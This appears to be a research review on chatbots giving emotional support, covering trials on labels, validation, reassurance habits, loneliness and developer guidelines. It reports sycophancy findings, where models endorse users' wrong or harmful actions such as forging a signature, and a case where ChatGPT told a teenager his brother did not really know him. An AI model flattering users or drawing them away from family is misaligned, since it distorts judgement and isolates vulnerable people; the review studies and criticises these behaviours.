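| Supposed partner and type of reply | Rated success (1–7) | Average fall in anger |
|---|---|---|
| AI, reappraisal only | 3.44 | 0.92 |
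| AI, reappraisal with validation | 3.82 | 1.18 |
| Human, reappraisal only | 4.03 | 1.24 |
| Human, reappraisal with validation | 4.30 | 1.49 |

With reappraisal alone, anger fell 0.32 points more under the human label, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This agrees with earlier research that Li and Shih cite, including nine experiments by Rubin and colleagues in which people found the same message less supportive when it was labeled as AI.

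The true effect could be smaller than Li and Shih reported. They left out 87 people who had been told they were talking to a human but didn't believe it. These may have been the people who found the replies most mechanical, and nobody was excluded from the AI groups for having the same impression. The researchers also recruited 161 extra people only for the human groups, so assignment wasn't completely random.

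The label may have had opposite effects because the situations differed. Someone who has just been told off for being late has reason to fear another person's judgement, and can avoid it by turning to AI. Li and Shih's employees were mostly complaining about other people, and probably valued a human expert's opinion. Timing may also have mattered, because Raveendhran and Foulk ran their bookshop experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when people may have had quite different ideas of what an AI system could say.

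Hu's 2026 experiment found similar results for the two labels, but with roughly 140 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small difference, such as a fifth of a standard deviation. Truthfully telling people that they are talking to a chatbot may slightly reduce their relief in some situations, but they still feel better afterwards.

### Validation or practical suggestions

Li and Shih's table also shows that, among employees who knew they were talking to AI, validation raised rated success by about 0.2 standard deviations and made anger fall further, by a slightly smaller amount. It did not significantly change their negative emotions in general.

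The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies by researchers in Manchester and Durham. The 1,233 participants responded to everyday scenarios such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The studies compared messages from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with messages written by people. The models' messages did better than people's for anger and fear, and about as well for sadness. Adding or removing a validating sentence made no difference to how helpful the messages were, but practical suggestions helped, whether a person or a model had written them.

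The small size of the experiments probably explains part of the conflict. According to *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier version of the research, the test of validation had 196 participants. If the researchers divided them into two equal groups, they had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect as small as Li and Shih's. The test of practical suggestions had 188 participants and did find an effect. Practical suggestions therefore probably matter more than validation, but validation could still help a little.

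The two teams also meant different things by validation. The Manchester and Durham team meant an acknowledgement such as "I totally understand why you feel sad." Li and Shih told their chatbot to use exclamation marks and to say that it shared the employee's feelings, with lines such as "I can't help but feel a bit hurt as well". Some of the benefit may have come from this show of warmth. An assistant that is honest about being an AI couldn't easily say that it felt hurt too, but it could say that the employee's anger makes sense.

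The rest of the reply may matter even more. As an example of reappraisal, Li and Shih's instructions told the chatbot that a colleague who makes someone angry might have personal problems and need support. Without any validation, this could sound as if the chatbot cared more about the colleague than about the employee. The messages in the other studies were meant to comfort, so they probably still seemed kind without the validating sentence. This would fit the finding by Greville-Harris and colleagues that avoiding invalidation matters more than adding validation.

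The results would then be compatible. Validation would help most before a suggestion the user might otherwise take as a dismissal, and least in a reply that is already sympathetic. Nobody has tested this directly, but an experiment could do so by adding the same validating sentence to a comforting reply, a practical one and one that defends the other person.

"Practical suggestions" is also a broad category that included breathing techniques, next steps and specific ways to reframe a thought. The finding therefore partly repeats the result from human listeners, that reframing helps beyond comfort alone. Models may already be good at reframing. *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, by Li, Herderich and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with trained people in research with 3,740 participants. Li and Shih summarise an earlier version, in which raters who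 didn't know who had written each reframing found GPT-4's more effective and more empathetic on average.

The mix of comfort and advice in a reply may matter more than the number of AI agents giving it. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Dyads to Groups*, gave people support from either one AI agent or a group. People found the group more helpful, but its size made little difference. The mix of emotional and informational support had a clearer effect.

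All these studies count less anger or more positive feeling as success. An employee who decides that a bullying manager needs support might feel less angry after five messages but also be less likely to report the manager. Li and Shih didn't ask whether the complaints were justified or what the employees did about them, so their results can't show whether the employees were better off.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

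In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did ask what people intended to do next. Some of these researchers also worked on *ELEPHANT*. The team first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, counting only replies that clearly approved or disapproved.

On 3,027 requests for general advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that models endorsed actions 49% more than people did, on average, across its tests. This appears to mean percentage points, because one of the human baselines is zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The difference on general advice was 48, which would mean the models endorsed about 87% of actions.

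The zero baseline comes from 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as lying about when documents were sent and forging a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

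Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were after an approving reply than after a disapproving one.

| Experiment | People | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
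| Imagined conflict, with the supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions about what had happened. In that experiment, people whose chatbot agreed with them were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, which implies averages of roughly 4.4 versus 4.9. Most of these people had therefore not given up on the relationship. But the change came from a single conversation, and a small effect could matter to someone who was undecided about answering their sister.

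In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had met with disapproval also apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. This analysis was exploratory, and it still measures intention because participants had no reason to send the letters.

A warm, humanlike tone didn't change either judgement, so a chatbot can be friendly without distorting how users see a quarrel. Telling people that the reply came from AI made no difference either, even though they trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality than one labelled as human. A label therefore won't protect users from a chatbot that takes their side. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be how they changed people's minds.

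People rated approving replies 9% to 15% better and were about 13% more willing to return to the model for similar questions. They also trusted the approving model more in the live chats, and often described such models as "objective" or "fair".

Every chatbot in the experiments either approved or disapproved, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutrality as agreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral AI in a three-week trial.

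A user may take a validating reply such as "Of course you're angry" to mean "Your sister was wrong", so the chatbot may have to say outright that it has heard only one side.

Less willingness to repair a relationship isn't always a bad result. A crowd had judged the participant to be at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The research on forgiveness suggests that making peace with someone who hasn't made amends can damage a person's self-respect. But the measure also included taking the initiative to improve things. If the chatbot's agreement makes the user in the funeral example less willing to talk to their sister at all, the grievance could go unaddressed, just as it could if the chatbot advised them to drop it.

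### What the trials measured

Sorted by what the researchers measured, nearly all the findings are about relief.

| Study | Outcome | When measured | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, chatbot or journal | Negative emotions, stress, loneliness | After each session | Relief |
| Hu and colleagues, AI or supposed human | Stress, loneliness, perceived support | After venting | Relief |
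| Raveendhran and Foulk | Fear of judgement, emotions, rated effectiveness | Immediately | Relief |
| Li and Shih | Anger, other emotions, rated success | Immediately | Relief |
| University of Manchester | Emotional improvement, rated support | After reading a message | Relief |
| Cheng and colleagues | Being in the right, willingness to repair | Immediately | Intended action |
| *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) | Anxiety and depression | One week later | General symptoms |

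The pilot trial in the last row is the only one here that followed up days after a single conversation. It randomly assigned Afghan women to an hour with GPT-4, an hour with a chatbot set up as a supportive listener, or a waiting list. They completed a questionnaire on anxiety and depression the day before the chats and a week after. With about 20 women in each chat group, the trial was too small to estimate the effect reliably. It also measured only general symptoms, so it couldn't show whether any particular event had become less upsetting.

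None of these trials measured whether people suppressed the feeling they had talked about, and none tested how they reacted to a reminder of the event days later, as Nils and Rimé did by showing their film again. Comfort from a chatbot may fade as quickly as comfort from a friend did in that experiment, but that is only a reasonable guess so far.

The nearest thing to evidence about suppression is a set of word counts from Raveendhran and Foulk's live studies, which covered words for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness. People who wrote to AI used about as many of these words as people who wrote to a human or thought they were doing so. In one of these studies, people also said they could express negative emotions more freely to AI, although their choice of words didn't show it. The chatbot evidently didn't stop people from expressing negative feelings during the conversation. The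 counts can't show whether people held back more after a comforting reply than they would have after a question, or whether they told anyone else what they had told the chatbot.

None of the trials recorded what people did afterwards. Cheng's participants said how willing they were to repair a relationship, but intentions can fade, and nobody checked whether they got in touch with the other person. Improvements in mood can fade too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a chatbot designed to seek a relationship with its users lifted their mood slightly in the moment, but the gain shrank as they kept using it.

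## Does repeated comfort teach people to avoid feelings or other people?

The relationship-seeking chatbot's effect on mood shrank over four weeks, while its users became more attached to it and more interested in AI companionship. People can evidently keep wanting comfort that helps them less and less. Clinicians who treat anxiety know this pattern well, and some think chatbots make it worse. In trials lasting several weeks, people became more willing to confide in AI, but there is little sign that this made them lonelier or damaged their relationships. Nobody has measured whether repeated comfort makes people avoid their feelings.

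### How relief becomes a habit

Negative reinforcement means that people do something more often because it removes something unpleasant, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. It helps to maintain obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have distressing unwanted thoughts and feel driven to do things that ease the distress. The psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude describes a typical case in a podcast interview with Hepburn, *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?* Someone keeps asking their partner whether they turned off the stove. The habit develops in steps:

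1. The person wonders whether the stove is still on and becomes anxious.
2. They ask their partner, who says that it's off.
3. The anxiety falls within seconds.
4. Because asking brought relief, the urge to ask is stronger the next time the doubt returns. The person also hasn't found out that the anxiety would have passed without an answer.
5. Eventually, only an equally quick and certain answer will calm them.

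Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, interrupts the habit at the second step. The patient leaves the house without asking and puts up with the doubt. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that researchers no longer think this erases the old fear. Instead, the patient learns a competing expectation, that the house probably won't burn down. To learn it, they have to stay uncertain long enough to see that the disaster they predicted didn't happen, and reassurance ends the uncertainty too soon.

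A partner who is asked the same question four times will usually stop answering, and the person asking gets embarrassed, but a chatbot will generally answer again. Zaboski and colleagues expect reassurance to do the most harm when it is fast, certain, tailored to the person's fear, free and unlimited. Users can also reword a question until the answer matches their exact doubt. A relative who always answered instantly and with complete certainty would cause the same problem, and a chatbot that admitted uncertainty should cause less of it.

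### What clinicians have seen and what researchers have measured

Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, apply this reasoning to general-purpose assistants. In their model, people turn to a chatbot because they can't bear uncertainty, feel they have to know something or want a perfect result. Each answer relieves the discomfort, so they come back and have fewer chances to learn that they could have managed without one.

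One of Aboujaoude's patients used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip, trying to guarantee the best route, departure time and price. With chatbots, the planning takes 10 to 12 hours. A travel agent or colleague would have lost patience, but the chatbot keeps helping to improve the plan. It is giving practical help rather than comfort, so even replies that don't sound soothing can keep an anxious habit going.

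The model is clinical reasoning based on observations of patients and early research. The general account of reassurance in OCD is well established, but a specialist clinic mostly sees people who are already struggling. Aboujaoude also thinks chatbots may cause anxiety in people who never had it before, and is still studying this. Zaboski and colleagues say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure treatment depends on. They propose experiments that vary the speed or certainty of the answers while keeping the source the same.

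The most direct data on reassurance from chatbots come from Reddit. For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) searched an OCD forum for posts mentioning AI or ChatGPT and analysed 100 of them. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear of being falsely accused of using it to cheat. Thirty-one described compulsions in which the writers asked AI for reassurance, confessed things to it or had it make decisions for them.

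Some writers had started asking a chatbot instead of other people. One said that they would otherwise keep asking their parents. Another had stopped bothering their friends with questions and thought the friends took this as a sign of improvement, but the writer was sending the same thoughts to ChatGPT. The friends may have welcomed the break, but they could no longer see that anything was wrong.

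Many writers knew they were performing a compulsion and asked how to stop. A few found AI helpful, including one who said it always got them out of a spiral. Another reported that ChatGPT eventually refused to give any more reassurance.

These posts show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Barkhuff sorted them alone, the sample was not random, and people who worry about their AI use have more reason to post. One poster had become more anxious since turning to ChatGPT for reassurance and asked whether that was the cause. The post isn't enough to tell, because people also seek more reassurance when their OCD is getting worse for other reasons.

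### Does this apply to anger and grief?

Reassurance seeking differs from ordinary requests for support because its purpose is to settle a doubt. Most grief doesn't involve that kind of doubt. The user in the funeral example knows that their mother has died, and "I'm so sorry" doesn't settle a question that they will need to ask again tomorrow. There is little reason to expect an evening of being comforted to start a compulsion.

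Guilt after a death is more like OCD. Someone might ask a chatbot every night whether they should have called the doctor sooner, and hear each time that they couldn't have known. The answer may be true and kind, but if they feel a stronger need to ask the next evening, they are in much the same position as the person who asks about the stove.

When a user is angry, a chatbot's agreement can reassure them. Someone who half suspects they are being unfair to their sister could ask whether she was in the wrong, be told she was, and ask again when the doubt returns. But people also enjoy being told they are right, so they may come back for that pleasure as well as for relief from doubt.

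The model applies most directly to the sister's texts. Suppose each text makes the user tense, and they open the chatbot instead of answering. The tension fades, which rewards them for not answering, and the next text is harder to face. This would be experiential avoidance even if the user confronted their feelings about the funeral by talking openly to the chatbot, because they would still be avoiding their sister.

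Negative reinforcement isn't specific to OCD, so the model could plausibly extend to grievances, but no one has tested this. Zaboski and colleagues expect it to fit even some related disorders poorly. For example, people who compulsively pull out their hair get relief mainly from the pulling, not from what someone tells them.

### Four weeks of conversations

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or to talk to a version with a neutral or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

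On average, people were less lonely at the end of the month, though they also socialised a little less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. The trial could test whether the voice or the topic mattered, and in the revised paper neither had a significant effect on these outcomes. In an early version, people who discussed non-personal topics cut back less on socialising, but the difference was tiny (a standardised coefficient of 0.05).

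People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers didn't control how long people used it, so those having a bad month may have talked to it more. Use was also light, at a little over five minutes a day on average and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters for a few minutes a day doesn't make people much lonelier than talking to it about other things, but it provides very little evidence about people who talk to one for hours every night.

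In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a later analysis of the same trial, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at whom people wanted to confide in. At the start and end of the month, participants had said whether they would rather take a personal problem to a human or an AI.

| Topic of the daily conversations | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
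| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

This result is stronger than most in this area because one group had non-personal conversations for comparison. Everyone used the same chatbot for the same month, so the passage of time or growing familiarity with ChatGPT can't easily explain why preferences shifted mainly in the other two groups. The chatbot was not designed as a companion or instructed to give emotional support.

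Shi and colleagues argue that people often come to rely on AI by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague and gets a warm reply. The reply is better than they expected, so they confide in the chatbot the next time they are upset. After a while, friends may seem slow, distracted or risky by comparison.

This is a reasonable explanation, but the preferences aren't enough to support it. People may have learned that AI is better at these conversations than they had thought, which isn't dependence. They also only said whom they would prefer to talk to, and in the same trial, the assigned topic made no significant difference to how much they socialised. A month of personal conversations seems to have changed people's preferences more than their behaviour, though their behaviour could change later.

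A smaller study also found that people who talked to an AI assistant about social and emotional matters became more comfortable asking AI for personal help and support. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to do this for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while a comparison group of 60 used AI as they normally would. Attachment to the assistant rose by about 33 percentage points in the active group. But one of the five suggested activities was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the assistant, so some increase in attachment is unsurprising. About a quarter of those who started the study dropped out.

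*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. This comparison is more useful for studying effects on relationships because the control group didn't talk to a chatbot. Overall, chatting made no significant difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships, so the effect may differ between users.

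### Loneliness over a year

Three or four weeks may be too short for a habit to affect someone's social life. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They asked whether people became lonelier after using social chatbots more, and whether they used chatbots more after becoming lonelier.

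Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the measure used. People who increased their chatbot use later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Greater use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

The two measures may capture different things. People can have as many friends as before and still feel that nobody really knows them, perhaps because they now have their most personal conversations with a chatbot. But a single question is more easily affected by a passing mood. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory. They observed what people chose to do, so something else, such as a divorce, could have increased both chatbot use and loneliness within a few months.

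Other studies suggest that distress often precedes dependence on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions. Their distress may also have come first, since they may have the most reason to look for support and the fewest other places to find it.

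### When people open up

Repeated conversations could also make people less avoidant. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied unpaid carers of ill or elderly relatives or friends. These carers often hide their worries to protect the person they look after, and have little time to see anyone else. Over five weeks, the participants had ten online conversations about everyday topics with Pepper, a humanlike robot.

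Over the weeks, the carers told the robot more about themselves and found it more comforting. Their mood improved after the conversations, and over time they felt less lonely and less stressed. By the end, they were more accepting of their role as carers, saw it more positively and blamed other people less.

This result counts against the idea that comfort teaches people to shut down, which predicts that the carers would have said less over time. But there was no control group, and some carers may have adjusted anyway or felt better because researchers took an interest in them. Lower blame is also hard to interpret. It could be a sign of emotional processing if a carer realises that nobody is at fault for a parent's dementia, but it could also mean that a carer has stopped blaming a brother who never helps and keeps doing all the work alone.

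*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a companion agent that remembers earlier conversations. Its responses depend partly on how strong the feeling is and whether the person can control the situation. Control matters because reappraisal seems to suit uncontrollable problems better. Nineteen people had 1,093 conversations with the agent over 14 days, about four per person per day. They reported more pleasant feelings after the guided conversations than before, and rated the conversations as increasingly helpful over the two weeks.

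People's use of the agent didn't reliably increase over time, as it might have if each conversation had made them want another. Their messages did get shorter, perhaps because they had less to explain to an agent that remembered them, or because they were putting less effort into describing what they felt. This study had no control group either, and two weeks is a short time for a habit to develop. Quan and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for no more than eight weeks.

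Better-controlled evidence suggests that repeated use can reduce anxiety when the purpose is treatment. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students were less anxious after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. Regularly returning to a chatbot is therefore not harmful in itself. The trial doesn't show what happens when people turn to a general assistant for comfort whenever they are upset.

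### Replacing conversations or making them easier

So far, there is stronger evidence that people change whom they want to confide in than that they lose human contact. The posts about OCD show that some people do replace human listeners with chatbots. But on average, a few weeks of moderate use don't seem to damage relationships, and the year-long study linked chatbot use to later loneliness on only one of its two measures.

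What a chatbot says may matter as much as how often people use it. Shi and colleagues cite US Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and presented itself as the one who knew him fully. One case can't show how often chatbots do this, but such a reply goes well beyond comfort because it gives the user a reason not to turn to his family.

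A case report, *Conversation-based AI for anxiety disorders might lower the threshold*, describes a woman who seems to have become less avoidant with a chatbot's help. She had avoided social situations since adolescence and had never sought treatment. After following recommendations from ChatGPT, she believed that her social phobia had partly gone, and she saw psychiatric professionals to confirm this. She may have been improving for other reasons, such as a job that made it impossible to avoid meetings, but the chatbot evidently didn't keep her from seeking professional help.

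When someone has a grievance, it matters whether the chatbot replaces a conversation with a friend or with the person who hurt them. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, but not whether they would still speak to someone who had hurt them. A user hurt by their sister could confide in a chatbot instead of a friend and still phone her.

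Someone who talked to a chatbot instead of a friend or relative would also lose information and help that people close to them can give. If they were upset that their sister missed a funeral, for example, a cousin might know why, or might have heard her say that she regrets it. Relatives can also pass on a message, or notice at a holiday that the two aren't speaking. A chatbot has only what the user types, and nobody else in the family learns that there is a problem.

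If the user talks to the chatbot instead of their sister, the grievance will probably remain unresolved, even if the user feels calmer each evening. A single conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people less willing to repair a relationship, so repeated agreement could make this more likely, although no one has tested that over weeks.

A chatbot could also make a difficult conversation with another person easier. A user whose sister wasn't there for them could try out a few ways of saying "it hurt that you weren't there" and find one that doesn't sound like an accusation. People on Reddit describe rehearsing difficult conversations like this, but researchers haven't followed them to see how many go on to have them. Rehearsal can also become a way of putting off the conversation. A user on their tenth draft of a text may want a guarantee that their sister won't be angry, which no wording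 can provide.

If the user's grievance were against their mother, she could no longer answer it, so talking to a chatbot wouldn't keep them from talking to her. They could still tell a friend or another relative about it, but they would have to come to terms with it without an apology.

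## How should an assistant reply, and how could the reply be tested?

An assistant has to judge when rehearsing a difficult conversation has turned into avoiding it. AI companies and researchers have published norms for emotional conversations, but these mostly concern dependence and crises and give less guidance on anger at a particular person.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting "real-world ties". Neither users nor outside developers can override this section, which allows a model to be warm but not to form a relationship that weakens a user's ability or wish to be close to other people.

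OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, which added guidance on teenagers and on questions that rest on false or unsupported premises. The guidance on premises could also matter for grievances, since the model can't check a claim such as "my sister doesn't care about me."

OpenAI illustrates the section with sample replies. In one, the user feels lonely, and the model offers to talk about that or something else and asks what would help most. In another, the user wonders whether to break up with someone, and the model leaves the decision to them but asks what was happening when their feelings began to change. Both questions let the user explore the feeling without pushing them toward an answer.

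The reply to a user who wants to stop talking to their friends is more doubtful. The model suggests that friends who don't understand straight away may still care, and asks whether the user has told them how they feel. But it hasn't asked what the friends did. Its advice is good if they were merely distracted, but smooths over the conflict if they have mocked the user for months.

OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard safety tests, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Search Engine Journal reports that the company uses the term for an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond by encouraging users to contact other people and seek professional help. After an update in October 2025, the company counted 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards.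 The count covers replies, so it can't show whether users became less reliant.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is the equivalent document for Claude. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship is good for them, whereas the patients with OCD went back to their chatbots because they felt compelled to.

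A trusted friend sometimes disagrees. In an earlier analysis of conversations, Anthropic found that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching or counselling chats, usually for safety reasons. Users also expressed more positive feelings as the conversations went on, which is evidence of relief.

The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* is for clinicians whose patients use chatbots for emotional support, and covers how to talk with them about it.

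### When to stay with a feeling

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI companions in Chinese and English, has the most detailed rules on timing. It draws on 25 psychological theories to define ten abilities, and AI judges score each one from 1 to 10. One ability, "holding ambiguity", means staying with a feeling without trying to settle it. Another, "emotion regulation", means helping the person see the situation differently, shift their attention, change the situation or calm down. The timing rules determine which ability matters most at each point in a conversation.

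| State of the user | What the companion should do first |
|---|---|
| Still unsettled, or wants company | Stay with the feeling |
| Asks what to do or how to think about it | Help to regulate the feeling |
| Has felt heard and begins to look ahead | Help to regulate the feeling |
| Condemns themselves as a whole ("I'm worthless"), and the facts contradict it or they ask the companion to agree | Acknowledge the feeling, then gently challenge the judgement |
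| In crisis | Stay present and direct them to help, without challenging them |

By these rules, the user in the funeral example first needs someone to stay with the feeling, because they are crying and have asked for nothing. Liu and colleagues deduct points for pushing solutions nobody requested and for judging a third party in a conflict. "Put the phone down and breathe" might therefore lose points, and "Your sister was selfish" certainly would. But the rule about challenging users applies only when they condemn themselves, so a companion could leave an unfair story about the sister unchallenged without losing points.

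For the test, Liu and colleagues had 28 models each talk to 500 simulated users in each language, in 20-turn conversations. Each simulated user had three layers of private thoughts and revealed them only if the model responded with specific empathy. If the model judged, lectured or rushed the user, the user hid a layer again.

One simulated user is terrified of getting married. She reveals more when a reply connects her fear to losing her say over her own life. She answers only "mm" to the warmest-sounding reply, which calls her "sweetheart", promises that the couple will be happy and suggests talking to her partner.

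Models that were better at staying with a feeling drew out deeper thoughts, even after the researchers accounted for overall ability (a partial correlation of 0.58 in English and 0.38 in Chinese), while those better at challenging users drew out shallower ones (−0.54 and −0.30). Scores for staying with a feeling varied the most, from 3.08 to 8.6, and even the best models were relatively weak at regulation and challenge. Only about 2% of replies earned deep trust.

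The researchers partly built these results into the test by designing simulated users to open up to patient replies and withdraw from hurried ones. They trained the simulator on real users' messages, but these contained so few good conversations with AI that the researchers had to invent many of the examples of deep disclosure. The study also didn't include human listeners for comparison, and it couldn't show that opening up helped anyone. Its rules on timing are best read as expert opinion, written so that a computer can score replies against them.

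### Nine norms and the evidence for them

The norms below combine published guidance with research on emotions, listeners and chatbots, and each is graded on its evidence. No norm has a strong grade, which would require at least two randomised experiments with chatbots that followed people for several days. A moderate grade means that experiments or consistent long-term studies support the main reason for the norm, but in a different setting or with a different comparison. A weak grade means that the evidence is indirect or doesn't cover an important part of the norm.

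| Norm | Main reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the feeling before trying to change it | Dismissive replies make people feel less safe, and one sentence of acknowledgement costs little | Weak |
| Validate the feeling without endorsing the account | Approving replies made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a relationship | Moderate |
| Ask whether the person wants to be heard, to understand or to act | Listeners tend to assume that people want comfort, even when they want another perspective | Weak |
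| Don't urge forgiveness or the other side's view before the person has stated the grievance | Forgiving someone who hasn't made amends can lower self-respect | Weak |
| Offer reframing as a question | Reframing reduced later distress when comfort did not, and a question is easier to reject | Moderate for reframing, none for the question |
| Lower arousal first when someone may act rashly or is in danger | Calming exercises can reduce anger, and some actions can't be undone | Weak |
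| Notice repeated retelling and say so | Going over an event without reaching a new view can keep distress going | Weak |
| Let a bereaved person set the pace | Talking more about a death doesn't seem to speed recovery | Moderate |
| Support difficult conversations with people | Only the other person can explain, apologise or change | Weak |

Support for acknowledging the feeling first is weak because nobody has compared replies that do this with replies that acknowledge it later. The norm on endorsement has better support, although the experiments behind it had no neutral reply for comparison. An assistant can't rely on users to notice when it takes their side, since untrained readers often missed this.

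An assistant should ask what the user wants only if they haven't already made it clear. "What should I say to her?" is a request for help to act, and it would be annoying to get back a list of kinds of help to choose from. Liu and colleagues also count too many questions as a fault.

The norm on forgiveness is about urging users to forgive, so if a user says they want to forgive their sister, the assistant can help them work out how. Someone has stated a grievance once they have said what happened, why it hurt and what they would like to happen now. The evidence concerns the effects of forgiving, so we can learn little from it about advising people to forgive or when to do so.

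Calming exercises had only a small and uncertain effect on people whom researchers had just provoked. A stronger reason to calm someone before they act is that waiting a night rarely does harm, while an insult sent at midnight can end a relationship. If someone is in danger, safety comes before every other norm. OpenAI's sample reply to a suicidal user acknowledges the pain of feeling that they have let people down, encourages them to contact someone they trust and gives crisis numbers.

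No study establishes how many retellings are too many. A reasonable default would be for the assistant to point out the repetition after about three conversations in which the user adds no new detail, interpretation or decision. It can do this only if it has a record of earlier conversations. Repetition may be an ordinary part of grieving in the weeks after a death, so the assistant should be slower to mention it during that time.

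Some of the evidence for supporting difficult conversations comes from a study of couples, in which direct requests predicted more change over a year. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young adults in the United States to design chatbots for situations like a conflict with a parent or partner. Participants wanted help sorting out their thoughts, rehearsing what to say and finding material that would help the other person understand. One described telling an AI system how someone usually reacted to important conversations, then asking it how to word things and how to end the conversation if necessary.

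This gives the norm only limited support. The conflict scenario described participants as turning to the chatbot "not to take your side", so the study can't show that they would prefer this help to agreement. Liu and Ishfaq also warn that such a chatbot can leave the user with all the work of repairing a relationship. The user in the funeral example might spend three evenings preparing for a conversation that the sister should have started.

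### The message about the funeral, answered over six turns

The conversation described here is invented, and it illustrates the norms without testing them. It starts from the user's original message about the funeral.

The assistant might begin, "You buried your mum without your sister there, and now she's texting about potatoes. No wonder you're angry as well as sad. Would it help just to talk, to work out what hurts most, or to think about what to say to her? You don't have to choose." The reply acknowledges and validates the feeling, then asks what the user wants. The question conflicts slightly with letting a bereaved person set the pace, because someone in tears may not want to pick from a list, so the reply ends by telling the user they don't have to.

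The user doesn't choose, but writes that they keep seeing the empty chair beside them. In its second turn, the assistant replies, "That sounds very lonely. I'd like to hear about the chair, or about your mum, if you feel like telling me." This lets the user set the pace. The assistant could have offered a comforting explanation for the sister's absence, but the user isn't talking about her right now.

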